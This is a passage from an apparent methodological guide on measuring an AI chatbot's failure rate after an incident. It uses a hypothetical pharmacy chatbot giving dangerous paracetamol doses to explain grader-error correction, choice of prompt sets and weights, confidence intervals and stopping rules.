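If investigators know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is $r$, the sensitivity is $s$ and the specificity is $c$, the share of answers that the grader flags is

$$f = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

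The first term is the real failures it catches, and the second is the acceptable answers it flags by mistake. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders. Suppose the pharmacy's grader flags 2% of answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The true rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%.

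If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the same grader would still flag about 1.1% of answers, and nine in ten of those flags would be false. The table uses 10,000 runs to show why.

| In 10,000 runs | True rate 1.1% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 112 | 10 |
| Real failures flagged | 101 | 9 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 99 | 100 |
| All flags | 200 | 109 |
| False flags, as a share of all flags | 49% | 92% |

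The grader makes about 100 false flags in each case, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and it wrongly flags 1% of them. The true failure rate in the left column is eleven times the rate in the right one, but the number of flags is less than twice as high. Reporting the flagged share as the failure rate would hide most of the difference.

The correction is only as accurate as the two percentages that go into it. If the specificity is 98.5%, the 2% flag rate implies a true rate of 0.6%, about half the first estimate. If it is 98%, the estimate is zero. To measure specificity, pharmacists have to grade a set of answers and compare their verdicts with the grader's. With 200 acceptable answers, wrongly flagging four instead of two lowers the measured specificity from 99% to 98%.

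*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes constant error rates across all of them. A specificity of 91 out of 94 is respectable but too low for the pharmacy. With 2% of answers flagged, the corrected failure rate would be −1.4%, which is impossible and means only that false flags could account for everything the grader found.

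Low sensitivity causes a different problem by making the bottom of the fraction small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. An extra 0.1 percentage points of flags raises the pharmacy's estimate by about 0.1 points if the grader catches 90% of failures, but by about 0.5 points if it catches only 20%.

The grader may also make different errors on a different chatbot. Suppose that after the chain's repair, the chatbot refuses to give doses and instead explains the dangers of an overdose. A grader that makes the error reported in *SARSteer* would flag many of those refusals as failures, and the repair would seem to have made things worse. The investigator should measure the grader's errors again on the repaired version.

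She can avoid applying error rates measured on one chatbot to another by having pharmacists grade a random sample of the answers she is counting. She then adjusts their failure rate for how typical the sample was. Suppose the pharmacists find failures in 1.2% of the sample, and the grader flags 2.3% of the sample but only 2.0% of the remaining answers. The sample probably contained slightly more failures than usual, so she lowers the 1.2% by some fraction of the 0.3-point gap. A fraction of one half gives 1.05%. Statisticians have formulas for choosing the fraction that makes the estimate most precise.

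### Reading the flags and some of the rest

People should read every flag before anyone calls it a failure. When METR searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the attack, its grader returned ten hits, of which METR counts only three to six as real. With so few hits, no formula can replace reading the passages.

Reading the flagged answers removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. In the pharmacy's 10,000 runs at a true rate of 1.1%, the pharmacists would confirm about 101 of the 200 flags, and about 11 failures would remain among the 9,800 answers that the grader passed. A random sample of 500 of those answers would probably contain one failure or none. If the pharmacists find one, it represents about 20 among the 9,800, which raises the estimate from 101 failures to about 121.

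The investigator can improve on a purely random sample here because doses are numbers. A simple program can pull out every passed answer that doesn't plainly give a limit of 4 grams or less, and the pharmacists can read all of those and a smaller random sample of the rest. When she adds up the failures, she has to weight each one from the random sample to account for the answers nobody read.

Reading some of the passed answers matters most when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model grader that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. The grader recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. If a grader never flags a correct answer, the corrected failure rate for a batch with no flags is zero, whether the grader catches 90% of failures or 20%. A company that reports a clean result from an automated check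 should therefore also report how many passed answers people read and what they found.

The pharmacists' checks apply only to answers about paracetamol. If the investigator adds questions about ibuprofen, which has a different limit, the grader may be better or worse at spotting mistakes, and she'll need to check it again on those answers.

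## Choosing the prompts the rate is about

Adding ibuprofen questions would also change the failure rate itself, because a failure rate is an average over prompts. The investigator chooses which prompts go into the average and how much each one counts. If prompt $i$ fails in a share $p_i$ of runs and has the weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the failure rate is

$$R = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 10% of runs when a customer uses the woman's words, and never when a customer asks "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" If the two prompts count equally, the failure rate is 5%. If nine customers in ten use the second wording and the investigator weights the prompts to match, it is 1%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the prompts and the weights to interpret them.

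### Four sets of prompts and the question each one answers

The investigator can start with the incident prompt and widen the set in steps. These figures for the pharmacy are invented.

| Prompts | Question the rate answers | Times asked in a year | Failure rate | Wrong answers in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident prompt | Would it happen again to someone who typed the same thing? | 500 | 10% | 50 |
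| Rewordings with the same meaning | How often does anyone who asks this get a dangerous answer? | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| All questions about doses | Can customers rely on the chatbot for doses? | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| All of the chatbot's traffic | How much of what it writes is dangerous? | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 600 |

Going down the table, the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.06% while the number of wrong answers rises from 50 to 600. The woman's lawyer will care most about the first row, because it shows how likely the chatbot was to mislead someone who asked her question. The chain needs the later rows to work out how many earlier customers to warn. Comparing the rows also shows that paracetamol accounts for 400 of the 500 wrong doses, so engineers should look for a fault specific to paracetamol before they rewrite the instructions for every medicine.

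The definition of failure has to widen along with the prompts. For the third row, the investigator needs each medicine's limit, and for the fourth, a definition of dangerous advice in general. Nobody can write a representative set of prompts for the fourth row by hand, so she would have to sample real conversations, as OpenAI has done with its own traffic.

### Building the set

The chain's logs are the best source of rewordings, because they contain what customers actually typed and how often. If the chain has deleted its logs, the investigator can ask 20 or 30 people to write the question themselves. She should describe the situation (a sore back, a box of paracetamol) without showing them the woman's sentence, or they will copy it. She can also quickly generate rewordings with a language model, but they will probably be tidier than real questions. *Medication counseling with large language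 models* (2026), which describes a chatbot for pharmacy customers, notes that someone with asthma is unlikely to call it "Asthma, for which I take medication containing glucocorticoids".

Untidy questions can have a different failure rate from tidy ones. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested a system that looks up the results of clinical trials. Putting questions in lower case, or using brand names or abbreviations, changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points, but typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. The pharmacy's set should therefore include "paracetomol" and "paracetmol" if customers type them.

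Each candidate then needs a check that it still asks the same thing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, has a good procedure for this. The researchers had a model rewrite each of 285 prompts once, with a list of details to preserve, such as the numbers and the order of the options. Two judges checked every rewrite, and the researchers dropped any that either judge rejected, without trying to repair it. They didn't use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. They read 50 of the remaining 262 and found no change of meaning.

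For the pharmacy, each version of the prompt should still ask about an adult, paracetamol and one day. "How much paracetamol can I take after a few beers?" may have a different right answer, so it belongs with the wider set of dose questions. The investigator should keep it because customers do ask it.

She also has to remove duplicates. If ten of the 40 prompts are the same sentence with different punctuation, that sentence gets a quarter of the weight by accident. When the prompts come from logs, she can keep one copy of each and weight it by how many times customers typed it.

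Prompts from users who set out to make a chatbot misbehave should go in a separate set with a separate failure rate, because a combined rate would depend mostly on how many of them the investigator happened to include. The line between these users and ordinary ones isn't always obvious. A customer who keeps asking for a higher dose because the pain is bad is an ordinary user, and prompts like hers belong in the ordinary set.

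Finally, the investigator should save a dated copy of the prompts and weights before she generates the answers she will report, as she did with the definition of failure.

### Forty ways to ask about paracetamol

Suppose she ends up with 40 wordings, including the woman's own, and runs each one 200 times. Of the 8,000 answers, 160 are failures, so the average failure rate is 2%.

| Number of wordings | Failures in 200 runs of each | Failure rate of each | Share of all failures |
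|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 6 | 3% | 15% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 40 | 20% | 50% |

Chance can't explain this spread. If every wording had a true rate of 2%, each would produce about four failures in 200 runs, and 40 failures from one wording would be practically impossible. The wordings with no failures may still fail occasionally, since a wording with a true rate of 0.5% would have about a 37% chance of producing none in 200 runs.

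A finding that gave only the 2% would hide that four wordings produce three quarters of the failures. If all four mention back pain, that phrase may be leading the chatbot to fetch the outdated leaflet, which the investigator can test. The 2% would also hide that the woman's wording is one of the two that fail 10% of the time. This isn't very surprising, because wordings that fail often also cause more incidents.

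The spread also affects the advice to customers, because it makes asking twice a much weaker check than you would expect from the average. Suppose a customer gets a dangerous dose, doubts it, and asks again in the same words in a new chat. If every wording failed 2% of the time, she would have a 2% chance of a second dangerous answer. With the rates in the table, and customers using the 40 wordings equally often, her chance is 13%, because her first wrong answer probably came from one of the wordings that fail often.

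Customers won't use the wordings equally often. If the two worst wordings make up 20% of real questions and the other 38 share the rest equally, the failure rate is 4.8%. If those two make up only 0.5% of questions, it is 1.1%. The investigator can calculate both figures from the same 8,000 answers, without running the chatbot again.

More runs won't settle which wordings should be in the set. Repeating the test on the same 40 wordings would typically move the 2% by about 0.2 points, while drawing 40 new wordings from the same large pool would typically move it by about a full point. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance across the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to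 separate the two kinds of variation. According to NIST's *New Report* on the work, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting invalid logic. On the tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more from one question to the next. An investigator who saw only the averages would think the models were equally reliable on both tasks.

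### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

In recent research, the method closest to the pharmacy test is Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows the idea from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration to reveal faults sooner. With a language model, the tester runs each prompt many times at several sampling temperatures and estimates its failure rate.

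Broadwater used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety test. Four models, GPT-4o and three open ones, answered each prompt 100 times at a temperature of zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A model graded the answers. For comparison, Broadwater scored the models the usual way, with three runs per prompt at a temperature of zero. Two of the open models looked almost equally safe on this score.

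| At a temperature of zero | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score, three runs per prompt (1 is perfect) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate, 100 runs per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Harmful answers only, 100 runs per prompt | 5.4% | 1.3% |

Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs hides real differences between models. That is probably right for single prompts, but this comparison doesn't prove it for averages. An average failure rate over three runs per prompt is noisier than one over 100, but it isn't systematically lower. On the usual scale, a failed answer loses at least half a point, so a score of 0.978 allows at most about 12 failures in 270 answers, while a failure rate of 19.5% would produce about 53. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap when the prompts are the same, so the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of runs, perhaps the grading.

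The stronger evidence shows that a small group of model-prompt pairs produces most failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used the same four models and reports using about 225 prompts. With three runs each, 81.7% of the pairs produced no failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled after 20 to 50 runs. That is enough to find the pharmacy's wordings that fail 10% and 20% of the time, but 50 runs would probably miss a wording that fails 1% of the time.

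The two papers report different effects of temperature. In the one with about 225 prompts, failures became more common as the temperature rose. In the other, three models' failure rates hardly changed, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. An investigator should therefore test at the temperature the chatbot used, and shouldn't assume that a higher one will produce the highest failure rate.

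Both papers keep the prompts fixed, unlike adversarial testing, where testers keep changing a prompt until something breaks. A meaningful frequency requires sensible weights as well as fixed prompts. Broadwater converts Gemma's 19.5% failure rate into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries, which would be true only if users sent the 90 test prompts in equal numbers, and they don't. Broadwater does add that the rates apply only to the conditions tested.

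### How far wording changes the answers

Broadwater lists rewording as a possible stress, but neither paper reports results for it. Earlier research found large effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which small format changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, by up to 76 points. Newer tests have had more mixed results.

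In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 370 harmful requests in four ways meant to keep the meaning, then sent all five versions to five models at a temperature of zero. No version was consistently the most dangerous, and the average share of unsafe answers stayed between 8% and 13%. But between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's highest rate of unsafe answers for any version was 14.9%, on the original wording, but 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer from it in at least one of the five versions.

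To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, and no request that had been safe became unsafe. They also used a model to check whether their rewrites kept the original meaning, and between 82% and 94% of each type did. Dropping the rewrites that failed this check lowered Gemini's figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The "at least one" figure isn't a failure rate, because it can rise but not fall as researchers add versions. It is useful as a warning that one wording may miss the problem.

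*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found the same instability in requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Across five paraphrases of each request, 25% of the requests got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, and 21% got only unsafe answers. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift in four models' behavior between its 262 rewrites and the originals. These results are compatible, because the average can stay the same while answers to individual prompts flip in both directions. The individual flips matter more to an investigator, since an incident starts with one person's question.

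She needs a baseline from repetition because a model's answers can vary even when the question doesn't. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same trial reports and asked whether treatments worked. When a model answered the identical question twice, its two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question had a positive slant ("Is X safe?") and the other a negative one ("Is X dangerous?"), they agreed 72.0% of the time. The slant had a real effect, but most of the disagreement would have happened without it. Switching between technical and plain language made no significant difference, possibly because the models were given the same documents. The pharmacy's chatbot searches for its own leaflets, so different wording could lead it to a different leaflet.

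Rewording can affect the grader too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small open models as graders that decide whether content broke a policy. With Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag" cut the false alarm rate on one test from 97% to 33%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on the same test only fell from 21% to 16%. The investigator should keep the grader's instructions fixed along with the prompts, and any finding should include the exact text of both. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies publish their settings, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining them.

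All these tests cover fairly common failures. For very rare harms, harmless rewrites of a prompt can shift the probability by orders of magnitude, so the choice of wordings matters even more.

### Why no set of prompts is neutral

The chain's lawyers could object that every one of these rates depends on a choice the investigator made. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises because we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. The woman typed a particular sentence, asked about paracetamol, and was a customer of the pharmacy. Her chance of a dangerous answer was 10%, 2% or 0.06%, depending on which of these descriptions we use. Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that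 defines it as frequency.

The natural reply is to report all of the nested rates and state which question each one answers. This works well against the charge that the investigator picked a convenient number. The 10% and the 0.06% don't conflict, because nobody would judge whether the woman's question is dangerous from a million chats about opening hours and cough syrup.

The reply works less well inside each set. It can be unclear whether two prompts have "the same meaning", so someone has to decide whether a question about a brand that combines paracetamol with caffeine belongs with the rewordings or with the wider topic. The choice of weights matters even more, since it moved the pharmacy's rate between 1.1% and 4.8%. Complete logs would settle the weights for past customers, but next winter's customers may ask different questions, and a new chatbot has no logs.

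Even the smallest set of prompts involves a choice. Suppose the chatbot fetches the outdated leaflet in about one in nine runs of the woman's prompt. It gives a dangerous dose in 80% of those runs and 1% of the others. Her chance of being given a dangerous dose was then about 10% when she pressed "send" and 80% once the chatbot had fetched the leaflet. Both figures are correct, but the first is relevant to questions about the chatbot as a whole and the second to questions about the leaflet.

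Investigators of AI incidents still have an advantage over most people with this problem. An insurer can't rerun one man's life, so it has to put him in a class with other people and argue about which class. An investigator with a snapshot can repeat the woman's exact prompt under the same conditions as many times as needed. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. Re-running one prompt comes closer to solving it for a single case than any table of similar customers could, though it only shows what the chatbot would do with that input.

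For the wider sets, the investigator can test whether the remaining choices matter by calculating the rate with equal weights, with weights from the logs, and with and without the doubtful wordings. The chain should keep the chatbot offline at either 1.1% or 4.8%, so nobody needs to argue about the weights. If the chain and the regulator had agreed that the chatbot could return once its rate fell below 2%, the weights would decide whether it returned, and they would need to agree on the weights before the test.

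## How many runs are needed and what interval to report

The pharmacy's investigator now has a definition of failure and a dated list of prompts. She still has to decide how many times to run each prompt, and how to report a failure rate that would differ slightly if she repeated the test. Both decisions depend on how much a count of failures varies by chance.

### The binomial model

Suppose each run fails with the same probability $p$ and no run affects another. The chance of one particular sequence of $n$ runs, with $k$ failures and $n-k$ acceptable answers, is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The failures could fall anywhere in the sequence, so the chance of $k$ failures in any order is that figure times the number of possible orders:

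$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a prompt fails 10% of the time and is run three times, a single failure could come first, second or third. Each of these has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%, so the chance of exactly one failure is 24.3%. If a prompt's true failure rate is 3%, the most likely result in 100 runs is three failures, but that happens only 23% of the time. The investigator would see one failure or none 19% of the time, and six or more 8% of the time.

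Runs of one prompt on a preserved snapshot usually fit this model, even if chance enters at several points within a run. If the chatbot searches its leaflets afresh each time and finds the outdated one in about one run out of nine, every run still has the same overall chance of failing. But if the chain's software saves the search result and reuses it for an hour, a hundred runs in that hour will all get the old leaflet or all miss it. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation, because server faults and rate limits can also link the answers, and warns that the uncertainty estimates may then be too optimistic.

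The investigator can guard against this by starting a new conversation for every run and spreading the runs over several days. She can then compare early answers with late ones and look for word-for-word copies, which at an ordinary temperature setting suggest that the service is returning stored answers.

She shouldn't lower the temperature to get steadier results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of AI tests from Anthropic, gives an example with true-or-false questions in which a temperature of zero stops the answers to each question from varying but triples the variance between questions. A wording that fails 7% of the time at the customers' temperature might never fail or always fail at zero, and neither rate would describe the chatbot that customers used.

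### Four ways to calculate the interval

A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a method that covers the true rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The textbook version takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Miller recommends intervals based on the normal approximation for benchmarks, standard tests that often have thousands of questions. These intervals work badly when failures are rare. Three failures in 100 runs gives a 95% interval of −0.3% to 6.3%, and no failures gives an interval of zero width, as if the chatbot could never fail. A 2025 position paper, cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), advises against the approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points.

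The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply, instead of the one that the observed rate implies. It keeps every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from $\hat p$. Solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 3 failures in 100, that is 1.0% to 8.5%.

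The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial formula. For three failures in 100 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which three or more failures would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a mild assumption about which failure rates are plausible and updates that assumption with the results. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters $k + \tfrac12$ and $n - k + \tfrac12$, and the interval is its middle 95%. By convention, the lower end is zero when there are no failures.

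The table's last column gives the share of 100-run tests whose interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 1%.

| Method | 3 failures in 100 | 35 in 500 | 0 in 300 | Covers a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.3% to 6.3% | 4.8% to 9.2% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 5.1% to 9.6% | 0% to 1.3% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 4.9% to 9.6% | 0% to 1.2% | 98% |
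| Jeffreys | 0.9% to 7.8% | 5.0% to 9.5% | 0% to 0.8% | 98% |

Wilson is a good default because its coverage averages close to 95% without making the interval wider than necessary. Its coverage can fall below 95% for particular rates, as it does here. Clopper-Pearson's never does, so it is the safer choice when an opposing expert will attack the method, though its interval is slightly wider. Jeffreys suits investigators who want to say that the rate is probably in a certain range, or who have earlier evidence to include. *Don't Pass@𝑘* extends this Bayesian approach to outcomes with more than two grades, which would let the pharmacy estimate the rates for all severity bands together.

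With 35 failures in 500 runs, the last three methods agree to within 0.2 percentage points. The choice of method matters only when there are few failures, and the investigator should make it before she sees the count.

### Seeing at least one failure, and seeing none

If a prompt fails at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ runs contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore requires 29 runs if the failure rate is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. An investigator who stops after 20 runs has checked only for fairly common failures.

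One failure in 299 runs gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Its Wilson interval is about 0.1% to 1.9%, so the true rate could be near the bottom of that range or many times higher.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If $n$ runs produce no failures, the highest rate that still had a 5% chance of producing that result is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small rates, this is very nearly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 runs means the failure rate is probably below about 1%, while a company that announces "100 tests without an error" has shown only that the rate is probably below about 3%.

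The rule of three gives 1% where the table gives 1.2% or 1.3%, because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. Any of these figures is acceptable if the investigator names the method in the finding.

### The pharmacy's results

Suppose the investigator has finished her main test and two pharmacists have read every answer, so the counts don't need correcting for a model grader's mistakes. These counts are also invented, but she will report them instead of the rates used earlier to illustrate the method. The incident prompt failed in 35 of 500 runs, a rate of 7.0% with an interval of 5.1% to 9.6%. She also ran 40 rewordings 50 times each, and 60 of those 2,000 runs failed, or 3.0%.

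If she treats those as 2,000 independent runs, the interval is 2.3% to 3.8%. That is about right for a claim limited to these 40 rewordings, but too narrow for a claim about everyone who asks the question, because the failures weren't spread evenly. Twenty-four rewordings never failed, ten failed once or twice, and the other six produced 46 of the 60 failures. Without the worst rewording, which failed 13 times, the rate would have been 2.4%.

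Two runs of the same rewording tend to agree, and the correlation $\rho$ between them measures how strongly. To estimate it, she compares the spread of the 40 observed rates with the spread that chance would produce. The variance of the rates is 0.00347, of which about 0.00052 is noise from having only 50 runs of each rewording. Dividing the remaining 0.00294 by the variance of a single run, $p(1-p) = 0.0291$, gives a correlation of about 0.1.

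This is the same problem as the agents on the shared message board, and the same correction works, with the 50 runs of one rewording in place of the agents. The number to divide by, called the design effect, is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. Dividing 2,000 by 5.9 gives an effective sample of about 339 independent runs. The interval to report for the rewordings is therefore 1.6% to 5.4%, which is two and a half times as wide as the naive one.

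Miller's simpler method averages the runs for each question and calculates the standard error from those averages. Here it gives 1.2% to 4.8%, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. The discounted Wilson interval fits a low rate better.

The correlation is an estimate that depends heavily on six rewordings. If ten of the 40 rewordings mention back pain, they may also fail together, and she should treat them as one group. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times larger once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates intervals that allow for repeated runs of the same question.

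### More rewordings or more repeats

However many times the investigator runs the same 40 rewordings, the effective sample can't exceed 40 divided by the correlation, or 400. Her 50 runs of each already give 339. The table compares other ways she could have done the test, assuming the same 3.0% rate and correlation.

| Rewordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Interval |
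|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 | 1.6% to 5.4% |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 393 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 690 | 2.0% to 4.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 2.1% to 4.2% |

Running the same sentences ten times as often, for 2,000 runs in total, barely narrows the interval. Spreading those 2,000 runs over 200 rewordings narrows it by nearly half. So for a claim about customers in general, adding rewordings helps more than adding repeats.

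Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by running 16 models on 99 programming problems with two prompts, five times each. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.95 because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating the runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the correct interval by at most 23%. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking of models were too close to separate.

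Those correlations come from one type of task at one temperature, so the pharmacy shouldn't rely on them. If its correlation were 0.6, the 2,000 runs would give only as much information as about 66 independent runs. The researchers suggest measuring the correlation with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, but at a 3% failure rate, three runs of each of the 40 rewordings would produce about four failures, too few to show any pattern. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of runs, which is to fit a curve to how success rates vary across tasks. With five runs per task, its results closely match those from 80 runs. The method also works with different prompt templates as the tasks.

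New rewordings take time to write and check, so the best balance depends on what they cost. If a new rewording costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs for each as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same rewording and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between rewordings. For the pharmacy, the first is about nine times the second. Suppose each rewording takes five minutes to write and check, and each answer takes a minute of the pharmacists' time, half a minute for each of the two. The formula then gives about seven runs per rewording. The hours that went into 40 rewordings would have covered about 183, with an interval of 2.0% to 4.4%.

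None of this applies to the incident prompt. Its 7.0% is a claim about one exact input, so every extra run of it helps.

### Stopping early

Suppose the investigator runs the incident prompt until it first gives a wrong dose, then reports the failure rate as one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 1%, rates reported this way average 4.7%, because a failure on the first run is reported as 100% and one on the tenth as 10%. A first failure on the 40th run is compatible with any true rate from about 0.06% to 9%.

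A company can make the opposite error. If a prompt fails 7% of the time, a set of 20 runs has a 23% chance of containing no failures. An engineer who runs five such sets has a 74% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and reporting only that set would be very misleading.

If the third run gives a wrong dose, the investigator should still call the chain at once to have the chatbot taken offline, and then finish the 500 runs.

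An investigator can stop after a set number of failures if she chooses that number beforehand. If she plans to stop at the tenth failure, the unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 9 divided by one less than the number of runs. If the tenth failure came on run 140, the estimate would be 9/139, or 6.5%.

Checking the results along the way to decide when to stop makes a wrong conclusion more likely, even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the chain and the regulator have agreed on a limit of 2%, and the true rate is exactly 2%. The investigator calculates a 95% interval after every 100 runs and stops as soon as it excludes the limit. Each interval has about a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 2%, but the chance that at least one does so is about 14% over five checks and about 19% over ten. If she kept checking indefinitely, she would be certain to get a wrong interval eventually.

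Broadwater suggests running each prompt until its estimated failure rate settles, which saves money but can miss rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of giving no failures in its first 50 runs, and the tester would stop there because the estimate had stayed at zero. Broadwater lists better stopping rules as future work.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and calculate the interval once. An investigator who needs to check progress can plan five checks and use a 99% interval at each. The chance that any of the five intervals misses the true failure rate is then at most 5%, and the interval for 35 failures in 500 runs widens to 4.6% to 10.5%.

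Statisticians have also developed intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops, known as confidence sequences. One version tests each candidate rate against the average of all possible rates, by comparing how well they predict the results so far. If the candidate is the true rate, the chance that the average will ever predict the results 20 times better is at most 1 in 20, however long the test goes on. The investigator can therefore discard any candidate once that happens and keep the rest. In terms of the binomial formula, she keeps every rate for which

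$$P(k) \ge \frac{0.05}{n+1}$$

For 35 failures in 500, this interval runs from 3.6% to 11.9%, instead of 5.1% to 9.6%. For no failures in 300, its upper limit is 2.9%, where the rule of three gives 1%. The extra width is a serious drawback for an investigator working alone with a fixed plan. It may be worth accepting when the chain's expert and the woman's expert share one stream of results and either might want to stop.

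### What official guidance covers

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers. The guide advises them to run each question several times, use a power analysis to decide how many questions they need, and report standard errors or intervals. It calls preregistration best practice, meaning that testers agree on their approach, and even review a draft of the results report, before they collect any data. The pharmacy's investigator could do this by writing her finding before the runs, with blanks for the numbers.

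The guide sets no minimum number of runs. It also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, which is what a failure rate after an incident measures. An investigator can use its procedures but can't claim that her test complies with it.

In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. Princeton researchers objected in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that it presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy may fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other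 on different tasks each time. They use five runs per task, which helps to reveal inconsistent agents across many tasks but is far too few for a single incident prompt. If a prompt fails 7% of the time, all five runs would succeed about 70% of the time.

NIST's separate statistical report is closer to the investigator's problem because it distinguishes a fixed set of questions from the wider population. In it, some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not across similar questions in general. NIST favors statistical models that estimate the variation between questions directly, which give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

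### Precision, decisions and cost

A rough estimate of the failure rate is enough to justify taking the chatbot offline. If four of the first 50 runs fail, the interval is 3.2% to 18.8%, and even 3.2% is far too high for a dose that could put someone in hospital.

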